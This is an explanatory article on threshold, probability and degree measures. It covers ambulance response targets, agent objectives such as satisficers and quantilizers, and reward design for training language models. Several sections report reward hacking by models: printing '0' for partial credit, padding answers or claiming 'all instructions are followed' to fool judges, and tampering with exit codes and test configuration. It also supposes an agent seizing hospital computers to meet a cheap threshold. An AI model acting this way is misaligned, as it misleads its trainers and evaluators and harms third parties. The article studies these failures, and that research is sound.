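Altering records also becomes less rewarding. Suppose a service handles 1,000 calls, and staff change 50 of the recorded times from 8:30 to 7:59. This would raise the result under the old target by 5 percentage points, but it would lower the mean by only about a second and a half. To improve the mean much, staff would have to change many more records or make larger changes, which auditors might notice more easily.

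A 90th percentile standard keeps the sharp cutoff of a percentage target, because requiring a 90th percentile of at most 15 minutes is the same as requiring the service to reach 90% of calls within 15 minutes. Publishing the percentile as a time shows how far a service is from the standard, but the slowest tenth of calls can still get slower without changing the percentile. Categories 1 and 2 also have a standard for the mean, which includes those calls, but categories 3 and 4 do not, so a service can meet its standards there however long the slowest tenth of patients wait.

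Using both the mean and the 90th percentile doesn't fully protect the patients who wait longest. Of the two imaginary services compared earlier, the one that leaves five in every 100 callers waiting an hour does better on both measures, with a 90th percentile of 10 minutes against 13.

Services can still gain from the way they categorise calls. If staff move a slow call from category 1 to category 2, the category 1 mean improves, and the call may look quick beside the others in category 2. During the trial, the share of calls in category 1 ranged from 6% to 11% across the three services. This range was much narrower than in the 2000s, and Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mostly to the services' different systems for assessing calls.

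### Results since the reform

Ambulance services in England now meet the 90th percentile standard for the most urgent (category 1) calls, but not the standard for the mean. In June 2026, the mean response time was 8 minutes 5 seconds and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 25 seconds. According to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), services have met the 90th percentile standard every month since December 2024, but have not met the standard for the mean since April 2021.

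Category 2, which covers about half of all incidents, is much further from its original standard. NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) gives a mean response time of 29 minutes 13 seconds for May 2026, against a standard of 18 minutes. NHS Providers (2026) reports that NHS England has temporarily relaxed this standard to 30 minutes. Like the lower Welsh targets of 2004 and 2005, the relaxed standard is easier to meet but does not make ambulances faster.

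These figures can't show whether the new measures work better than the old one. UK Parliament's *Ambulance Services* (2019) records the government's warning that response times from before and after the reform are not comparable. The reform also changed the categories, timing rules and dispatch rules at the same time as the measures, so even comparable times would not isolate the effect of replacing a percentage with a mean.

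Other pressures have changed. Ambulances lost over 600,000 hours waiting at hospitals in 2016, and Turner and colleagues expected rising demand to limit what any new system could achieve. May 2026 was the busiest May since current records began in 2017. In June, a heatwave brought more acute incidents and slower responses, according to *National Ambulance Data* (2026), a report by the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE).

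## What does an agent do when it optimises a threshold, a probability or a degree?

When the government judged ambulance services by a percentage, some managers raised the percentage in ways that did nothing for patients. Software with a percentage as its objective could do the same. Analysts write a goal model to compare designs, and they can overrule a calculation that looks wrong. An agent that chooses its own actions looks for whatever scores best, so a small flaw in its objective can change what it does. ("Agent" here means this kind of software. In KAOS, an ambulance crew is an agent too.)

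The measures in goal models suggest three objectives for such an agent:

- Threshold: reach the required satisfaction rate at the least cost.
- Probability: make full satisfaction as likely as possible.
- Degree: make the average degree of satisfaction as high as possible.

Cailliau's procedure for choosing countermeasures starts with the first objective. If no combination of countermeasures reaches the required rate, the software switches to the second objective, ignoring cost and maximising the satisfaction rate.

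### Ten checks and two policies

Suppose an agent updates an ambulance service's dispatching software every night, and ten automatic checks test the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Under policy A, the software passes all ten checks on 90% of nights and none on the rest. Under policy B, it passes nine checks every night and always fails the tenth.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
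|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: all ten checks on at least 85% of nights | 90% | 0% | A |
| Probability of passing all ten | 90% | 0% | A |
| Average degree | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |

Both policies fall short of a required rate of 95%, so Cailliau's fallback selects A. The two policies tie under the degree objective, so the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. If A's success rate fell to 89%, the agent would choose B.

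Which policy is better depends on what the tenth check tests. If it tests whether the monthly statistics page loads, B is better, because the control room has working software every day. If it tests whether orders reach the crews, A is better, because its software works nine days in ten and B's is useless every day. If it tests whether orders carry the right address, B could be worse than useless, because an update that passes nine checks looks almost finished and someone might put it into service. A's failures are hard to miss, and staff can go back to the previous day's version.

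Whether the agent can try again also matters. If it can repeat a failed update, and the two attempts are independent, A succeeds on 99% of nights, while repeating B changes nothing. If a broken server caused the first failure, though, the second attempt will probably fail too.

A threshold can also favour B. If the service requires at least nine checks on 95% of nights, only B qualifies. The requirement has to specify both how much of the task the agent must complete and how often.

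### Paying for the last few per cent

Suppose one way of preparing the update costs €10 a night and passes all ten checks 96% of the time. A more elaborate way costs €400 and passes them 99.9% of the time. If the required rate is 95%, the threshold agent takes the €10 option and doesn't try to improve on it. An agent that maximises the probability pays the €400, and it would pay €1 million for 99.99%.

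The extra €390 a night prevents 39 failures in every 1,000 nights, or €10,000 per failure prevented. That is worth paying if a failed update leaves callers without an ambulance, but not if it only leaves the statistics a day out of date. Neither agent weighs the cost of preventing a failure against the harm the failure would do. The threshold agent would reject the 99.9% option even if it cost only €10.01 a night.

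Planning researchers study this problem in Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains where an agent chooses an action in each state and each action has a cost. Some planners first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that such a planner may accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

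Their example is a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Each stroke has an 80% chance of moving the swimmer forwards and a 20% chance of letting the current carry them one step closer to the waterfall. There is also a perfectly safe bridge 10,000 metres away. If crossing takes five successful strokes, a swimmer who starts ten steps above the waterfall gets across more than 99.99% of the time, but the planner still chooses the bridge.

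Freire and Delgado's solution is to give every run a utility, a number that expresses how good its outcome is:

utility = u(cost) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and u(cost) if it doesn't

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays within fixed bounds, such as 0 and 1. K is a bonus for reaching the goal. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. A bonus above 89 guarantees that the agent chooses the first. With a bonus of 10 and the function u used in the experiments, the second scores higher, about 9.7 to 9.0, if failed runs score nothing. Someone still has to choose K, but the choice makes the value of reliability explicit.

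### Skipping the expensive cases

Another fault of a least-cost agent with a required rate is that it can meet the rate by skipping the most expensive tasks. Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks cost €1 each and the other five cost €20 each. Doing all of them costs €195. An agent that needs only 95% minimises its cost by skipping the five expensive tasks and paying €95. Ambulance services with a percentage target had a similar reason to neglect remote villages.

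Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, find a "failure-seeking bias" in planners that treat giving up as free. They keep the required success rate but enforce it through Freire and Delgado's bonus, and give a formula for a K large enough to guarantee that rate. The agent earns the bonus for every success, so it has a reason to attempt even high-cost tasks, provided the bonus exceeds their cost. On two standard test problems, one about routing aircraft, this method avoided the bias and had a much lower cost than maximising the probability first.

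### Would a threshold restrain a powerful agent?

Some AI safety researchers hope that an agent that stops at "good enough", a satisficer in Herbert Simon's sense, would do less harm than one that maximises. An objective rarely includes everything people care about, and the most extreme actions are often the ones that exploit what it leaves out. For example, an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market might cause a crash, because its objective doesn't rule that out. A satisficer has less reason to look for extreme actions.

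How much a threshold restrains an agent depends on where the threshold lies. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the example of an animal that must find food about every second day, so it needs a feeding ground with at least a 50% chance of food. If the best ground offers a 60% chance and the next best 40%, only the best is good enough, so satisficing is the same as optimising.

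A threshold can also be too high for any option to reach. In Cailliau's cooling example, the best combination of countermeasures reaches 97.18%, but elsewhere he requires 99% of the same system. With that threshold, the software would maximise the rate and ignore the cost, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of restraint, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, say. No action is then more than ten times as likely as in the original distribution. If people would take a disastrous shortcut once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer takes it at most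 once in 1,000 times, whereas a maximiser would take it every time if it scored best.

The protection weakens if the agent picks from the top 1%, where the factor is 100, or if it makes many choices in a row. If it draws again from the top 10% at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the starting distribution.

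In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forwards earned points for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise the points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1%. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse. Much of the improvement over the maximisers therefore seems to come from copying people, and the experiments give little evidence that the added optimisation is worth having.

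A third approach comes from a team supervised by Jobst Heitzig. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, in place of a quantity to maximise. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. If it has to pass nine checks on average, it can choose an action freely, perhaps one that passes seven, and balance it with another that passes ten:

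1/3 × 7 + 2/3 × 10 = 9

The freedom to choose the first action leaves room for safety rules, such as preferring actions with predictable results.

An aspiration about averages, like the degree objective, doesn't distinguish policy A from policy B. Both pass nine checks on average, so both fulfil this one. But an aspiration can also include probabilities of events. The service could require that the agent passes all ten checks on at least 85% of nights and fails all ten on at most 1%. Policy A would then break the second condition, and policy B would break the first. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm fulfils any feasible aspiration, but it needs an accurate model of the agent's environment. Their numerical experiments concern how much computing the algorithm needs, so they don't show whether such an agent would cause less harm.

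### The cheapest way to satisfice may be to maximise

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a threshold won't restrain an agent that can modify itself. A satisficer that has to reach an expected total of nine paperclips could work out a plan for making them, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning until then. The maximiser's expected total is at least as high as the satisficer's, so becoming a maximiser meets the threshold whenever staying a satisficer does. It may also be easier than working out a plan.

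This shows that a satisficer could accept the maximising policy, but not that it would choose it. If the agent already expects 9 paperclips, it gains nothing by changing itself. A reader of Armstrong's post replied with a case in which it does have to change. On a game show, the agent gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. An agent that takes the first satisfactory offer expects 8.5, which is below its threshold of 9. A maximiser would refuse the 9 paperclips, so it expects exactly 9. The agent has to change only because its threshold is so high that only the best strategy meets it, as with the single good feeding ground. With a threshold of 8.5, it could stay as it is.

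Other readers suggested capping the utility of each outcome, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. This rules out some absurd gambles. A one in 10 billion chance of 100 billion paperclips yields ten on average, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer, but it is almost worthless under the cap. An agent that maximises a capped utility is still a maximiser, however. It will keep paying to make the nine paperclips more certain, like the agent that paid €400 for the update, and Armstrong imagines it obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

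Under the least-cost rule in goal models, the agent chooses the cheapest policy that meets the threshold, even if that policy is unsafe. It would choose a €10 update over a €400 one. But if it could reach 99.99% for €5 by taking over a hospital's computers without permission, it would do that instead, because that would be the cheapest policy above the 95% threshold. The agent would avoid this policy only if the cost included the harm to the hospital or a separate rule forbade the action.

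Armstrong's objection applies less to quantilizers. Creating a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but if this is very rare in the starting distribution of human actions, the quantilizer will rarely do it either. Armstrong's argument is purely theoretical and assumes that becoming a maximiser is easy, but it is still a good reason not to treat a threshold alone as a safety measure.

### What formal methods measure

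Researchers in control and planning have built versions of all three objectives. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), an agent learns by trial and error to maximise either the probability of satisfying a specification or the average "robustness", which is a kind of degree. The specification is written in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities, such as a water level, should behave over time.

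Robustness is the margin by which a goal is met or missed. If the water must always stay above 2 metres, and the readings are 2.5, 2.1 and 3.0, the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.1. If the second reading were 1.9, the robustness would be −0.1. For a goal that has to come true only once, the robustness is the largest margin.

Q-learning, the method in the title, adds up rewards step by step, which doesn't work directly for a largest or smallest value. The paper therefore approximates the largest value with a sum:

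max(r₁, …, rₙ) ≈ (1/β) × log(e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βrₙ))

The rs are the margins. A larger β makes the approximation closer. With margins of 0.1 and 0.5 and β = 10, the formula gives 0.502, compared with the exact answer of 0.5.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of satisfaction. This can't be true in general. Suppose one ambulance service arrives a minute early on 90% of calls and a minute late on the rest, while another arrives ten minutes early on 60% and a minute late on the rest. The second has the higher expected robustness, with an average margin of 5.6 minutes against 0.8, but it is late four times as often. The claim needs some restriction on how the margins vary.

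*Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models* (Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos, 2024) reviews several other methods, which deal with tasks that the agent can't complete. Some planners rank the parts of a task by priority and look for the plan with the fewest violations. Others choose the path that comes closest to satisfying the whole formula, by some measure of distance. Both need someone to decide how bad each violation is.

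Cossentino and colleagues propose measuring partial satisfaction by the effort needed to reach full satisfaction. This lets an analyst compare goals with different units, such as a kilometre of road and the brightness of its street lights. A manager learns little from knowing that nine checks out of ten are done, since the tenth could take five minutes or a month. But effort doesn't measure how much harm the missing part causes. A missing address check might take only a minute to add, yet without it an ambulance could go to the wrong street.

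Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*, give each goal a progress metric and a completion value, the level at which the goal counts as achieved. The agent estimates its current progress and an upper bound on what it can still reach. In their chemical leak example, if a rescue team has to search three forest tracks but has daylight for only two, the upper bound is two and the completion value is three. The team knows in advance that it can't finish, so it can ask for help or agree on a smaller goal. If it overestimates the upper bound, it keeps pursuing a goal it can't achieve, and if it underestimates the bound, it gives up too soon. The framework is abstract, and they leave its implementation to future work.

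These methods would treat policy B, with its nine checks every night, in different ways:

| Method | What it measures | Result for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying a temporal-logic task | Share of runs that satisfy the whole formula | 0% |
| Constrained decision process | Cost, among policies that reach a required rate | Ruled out |
| Robustness in signal temporal logic | Margin of the worst requirement | Negative, by the margin of the tenth check |
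| Least-violating plan | Number or priority of the violated parts | One violation |
| Effort to satisfaction | Work still needed | Whatever the tenth check takes |
| Progress metric | Progress towards the completion value | 9 out of 10 |

### When pass or fail gives an agent nothing to learn from

An agent with a good model of its environment can calculate that a plan has a one in 1,000 chance of success and look for a better one, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to succeed before it can find out what success requires. If an untrained agent passes each of ten independent checks half the time, it passes all ten in one run out of 1,024 on average. If it passes each check one time in ten, it passes all ten once in 10 billion runs. Every run before the first full pass scores zero, so the agent can't tell which of those attempts were better.

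The number of checks passed already varies in the first few runs, so the agent can start learning immediately. Robustness also measures how badly a check failed, so an ambulance that is one minute late scores better than one that is an hour late. It measures how comfortably a check passed too, so an agent that passes every time still has a reason to widen a dangerously thin margin, which a pass/fail score would not give it.

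Graded scores help only if partial success leads towards full success. If passing all ten checks requires a completely different design, an agent that gradually improves from six checks to nine may be moving away from that design. A designer can guard against this by training the agent on the degree of satisfaction, then deciding whether to use the agent based on how often it passes all ten.

### Points for the easy parts

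In van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's example, the rescue team has too few people to do everything, so the commander suggests setting up two of the three road blocks. Headquarters refuses because people could enter the danger zone by the open road, which would create more evacuation work. The commander agrees that another team will set up the third. By contrast, a partial search of the forest may be well worth doing, since every person it brings to safety is a gain.

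A simple average would give the road block and the forest equal weight. Suppose the team has two hours. The missing road block takes both hours, and each of four other tasks takes half an hour. If every task earns one point, an agent that maximises the degree does the four short tasks and leaves the road open, scoring 4 out of 5.

Giving the road block five points would fix this case, because the short tasks are worth only four in total. But if someone later splits each short task into two and gives each half its own point, the short tasks are worth eight points for the same work, and the road stays open again. An agent can always make up for skipping an essential part if the easy parts earn enough points, and how many they earn may depend on how finely someone divided the list.

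### When top goals compete

The same problem arises between top goals. Cailliau's method normally considers one top goal at a time. When several compete, he combines their satisfaction rates into a sum weighted by priority and treats that sum as a single goal.

Suppose an ambulance service wants to reach callers in time and also to give crews their rest breaks, and is comparing two designs:

| | Callers reached in time | Rest breaks taken |
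|---|---|---|
| Required rate | 95% | 80% |
| Design X | 97% | 70% |
| Design Y | 92% | 90% |

If the two goals have equal weights, Y scores 0.91 and X scores 0.835. If timely arrival has a weight of 0.8, both designs score 0.916, and above that weight X scores higher. The service can measure all four satisfaction rates in the table, but it can't determine by measurement whether the right weight is 0.75 or 0.85. Letier and van Lamsweerde objected to weighted scores for this reason.

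The sum can also hide a violation. With equal weights, the combined required rate would be 0.875, and Y's 0.91 exceeds it even though Y misses the standard for reaching callers. The sum would also hide X's low rate for rest breaks if that goal had a small enough weight.

The service could keep the two required rates separate, as Dima and colleagues do with their aspirations. Neither design would then be acceptable, and the service would have to find a third design or decide openly which requirement to relax. Choosing 95% and 80% also requires a judgement about what matters. But managers can check each rate against records, and a good result on one goal can't hide a bad result on the other.

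### Constraints first, degrees second

These weaknesses suggest a mixed design, with hard constraints for the essential parts and a graded score for the rest. An agent could apply it in four steps:

1. Take the list of essential conditions, each with its own required rate.
2. Discard every policy that misses any of these rates.
3. Among the remaining policies, choose by the average degree of satisfaction on the other goals, with a limit on how much to spend.
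4. If no policy remains, report this and ask which condition to relax.

Suppose the tenth check tests whether orders reach the crews, and the service requires it to pass on 95% of nights. Policy A passes it on 90% of nights and policy B never does. Policy C passes it every night, but passes only seven of the other nine checks. C has an average degree of 0.8, the lowest of the three, so it ranks last under the degree objective. It also never passes all ten checks. The mixed design still chooses C because it is the only policy that meets the 95% requirement.

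Each constraint needs a required rate below 100%. If the agent has to make an essential condition as certain as possible before it considers anything else, it will walk 10,000 metres to the bridge. With a required rate of 95%, though, the agent may let orders fail on one night in 20 if that earns it a few more points on the other checks. Roche and colleagues' bonus for every success would reduce this incentive, and so would also counting the essential check in the graded score.

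The fourth step works only if waiting is safe. An agent that can't update the software can leave the existing version running while it asks. A rescue team at a chemical leak can't wait for headquarters to reply, so it must be told in advance which condition to give up first. Cailliau's fallback, which maximises the satisfaction rate regardless of cost, is one such instruction, though it suits a cooling system better than a software update.

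The design also depends on someone knowing which parts are essential. An agent could satisfy every constraint, earn a high score and still send ambulances to the wrong address if nobody had thought to write an address check.

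## What happens when language-model agents are rewarded by degree?

In theory, a pass/fail reward can give an agent nothing to learn from, while points for partial success can lead it to neglect the part of the task that matters. Since 2025, researchers have compared the two kinds of reward on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

In these experiments, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and a set of tests or a second model scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The most common method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). If every answer in a group has the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

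Most of the experiments train models to give a single answer. Few involve agents that work through many steps, so the results may not apply fully to longer tasks.

### Credit for each test passed

Programming problems usually come with a set of tests, so researchers can try both pass/fail and pass-rate rewards on the same problems. A pass/fail reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests the program passes, so passing 8 out of 10 earns 0.8.

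In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with each reward on 3,521 problems and tested them on 403 others. They trained one of the models a second time with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. In the table, a problem counts as solved in 16 tries if at least one of 16 programs passes every test.

| Model and method | Pass/fail reward, one try | Pass-rate reward, one try | Pass/fail reward, 16 tries | Pass-rate reward, 16 tries |
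|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first row, the model initially learned faster with the pass-rate reward, but the lead disappeared. With 16 tries, models trained with the pass/fail reward solved seven to nine more problems in all four rows. That difference is too small to settle any one comparison, but its direction is consistent.

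Li and colleagues then studied 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. A pass-rate reward hardly changed the model's probability of writing a correct program for these problems, although it should help most here, where a pass/fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

This happens because a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. In one problem, the program must compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplies everything together and then divides by each number passes 84% of the tests but is too slow for the rest. Another program takes a better approach but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. Suppose it passes 20%, and two other programs pass 10% and 6%. The four programs would average 30%, so training would reinforce the slow program and discourage the one that needs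 only a small repair.

Li and colleagues had another model sort the failed programs into those that were nearly right and those that took a wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of these, the top-scoring program with a wrong approach scored higher than any nearly correct program. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to a pass/fail reward after a third of the training.

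### Too many easy tests

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also got poor results from raw pass rates, but found a form of partial credit that worked. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems. In the main experiment, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one.

They trace the trouble to the number of easy tests. In 53% of the problems in one dataset, over 90% of the tests were ones that most of the model's programs already passed. If a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, the easy tests make up 90% of the pass rate. The same fault leaves a road open when someone splits the easy tasks on an agent's list into smaller ones, because the easy tasks then make up more of the score.

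Wang and colleagues therefore divide each test's credit by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, so the nine easy tests together count about as much as the hard one. They then give extra weight to tests that few programs pass, and add a separate reward for passing the whole set. These are the results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site:

| Reward | Problems solved |
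|---|---|
| Pass/fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% |
| Adjusted partial credit | 37.6% |
| Revised full-pass reward | 34.7% |
| Adjusted partial credit and revised full-pass reward | 40.4% |

The best result is 8.8 points above standard GRPO, but partial credit accounts for only 5.8 of those points. The rest comes from changes to the full-pass reward, such as favoring solutions that need fewer attempts. The gain was smaller across six benchmarks, averaging 3.1 points with four attempts and 1.3 points with one.

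### Earning points by printing "0"

A badly chosen partial reward can teach a model to earn that reward without trying to solve the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3 4B to program in Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem, such as ones that just printed "0". It ended up worse at Lua problems than a version trained on Fortran.

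The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds 5% of the time, crashes 50% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is

0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14

Printing "0" earns a reward of 0.2 every time. Serious attempts would earn more once the model got better at them, but it can't get better at them if it has stopped making them.

A model given partial credit can also learn only the easier half of a task. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a model had to meet two requirements and earned 0.5 for each. When it already met one much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only that one from partial credit but could learn both from a pass/fail reward. In other cases with the same imbalance, it learned both quickly from partial credit and failed to learn from pass/fail.

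Rewards for long tasks often depend on signs of progress, which an agent might fake. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives an agent credit for stages such as loading the data and training a model. A program prints a message to confirm each stage. A separate copy of the language model adds the commands that print these messages, because the agent could otherwise print "loaded data" without loading anything.

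### Scoring answers with a rubric

No set of tests can check whether medical advice is good. Researchers therefore use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria, and have a second language model judge whether an answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding common mistakes 0.9.

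One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and a safe dose), three important ones, an optional one and a mistake to avoid, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets all the other criteria scores

4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81

Gunjal and colleagues got better overall results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Using these marks as the reward raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on a science exam, compared with using marks from a judge that had no rubric. Both judges gave graded marks, so the gains show that rubrics help a judge, but not whether graded rewards work better than pass-or-fail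 ones.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, rewarding it either for meeting every criterion or for the share of criteria it met. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | Developer's standing instructions | Average |
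|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the better average, which is unsurprising because the benchmark uses the same rule. The graded reward did much better on instructions from earlier in a conversation, but it made the model worse at complex instructions than it had been before training. He and colleagues also tried an equal mix of the two rewards and report an average of 55.7. The three results behind that figure average 52.8, so the mix may have done worse than either reward alone.

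Graded rewards did better in some experiments on reasoning. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a rubric reward gave better results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, than a reward of 0 or 1 for the outcome. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% accuracy when each step of its reasoning earned its own credit, 69.0% when the whole answer received one rubric score, and 67.3% with DAPO, a standard training method.

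### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can earn a high rubric score without giving a good answer, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fooling the judge and exploiting gaps in the rubric.

To measure the first, they took the criteria that the judge had newly accepted since the last check and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required statements.

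A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. Three leading models compared the original model's answers with those it gave after medical training with the stronger judge. When given the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults.

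Mahmoud and colleagues used only weighted sums, so their results can't show whether partial credit caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by changing how the criteria are combined. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

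| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| All groups merged into one pass/fail verdict | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The weighted sum produced the worst trained model on both measures. When asked about a baby with a fever, that model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Length was not the main cause, because a version with answers 42% shorter scored barely higher on appropriateness, at 27.1.

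The incentive was already visible before training. Under the weighted sum, adding a relevant item's name without any analysis raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Partial credit for a whole group of criteria did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring of the group, which suggests that the damage comes from rewarding each criterion separately. A single pass/fail verdict also avoids this, but about two-thirds of the groups of answers then had identical scores, so the model learned nothing from them. Every trained model in the table, including the one trained with the pass/fail verdict, gave far less appropriate answers than the untrained model. A language model judged appropriateness, so doctors still need to confirm these results.

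With weighted sums, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

### Do vetoes help?

A veto sets the whole score to zero when an answer fails on something essential. *CARE* (2026) applies a veto when an answer breaks a rule against reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies one when an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under that rule, the answer with the wrong dose of bicarbonate drops from 0.81 to 0.

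Each failure clause in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a smaller-scale veto that cancels the credit for a group of criteria if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Adding these clauses raised appropriateness from 34.5 to 36.8, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs. They had a clearer effect on the incentive. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 with rewritten groups and failure clauses.

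He et al. saw their model add claims to its responses that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria, one against such claims and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. Their usual reward requires every criterion to be met, so a response that fails either one gets no reward. They report that this stopped the problem, but give only examples, not rates.

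A veto also brings back the weakness of pass/fail rewards. If a model gets the essential part right 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail on 66% of problems. Every score is then zero, so the model can't learn which answers came closest.

Pass/fail rewards don't prevent hacking either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes coding models that fake a complete pass by tampering with the testing process instead of solving the problem. Some manipulate a program's exit code, and others use a configuration file that controls the tests. Manual inspection of 400 suspected cases confirmed all of them. Partial credit adds further ways to cheat, such as printing "0" or listing relevant-sounding items, but the experiments differ too much to show which kind of reward leads to more hacking overall.

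### How far a checkpoint score can mislead

Researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a trained agent. Many recent benchmarks report partial progress as well as completed tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, averages 27 checkpoints per task.

The average checkpoint score can be far above the share of tasks completed. If an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task on only

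0.97²⁷ = 44%

of attempts. At 90% per checkpoint, it completes 6%. But real failures tend to cluster, since an agent that can't log in will miss everything that follows. If the agent either passes all 27 checkpoints or none, the two scores are equal. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 90%, and nobody can work out a satisfaction rate from it.

Tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) took agents an average of 89 minutes. The best of 17 models earned at least 95% of the available credit on 28.3% of tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. Agents often made partial progress and then ran out of time, or stopped early without properly checking their work.

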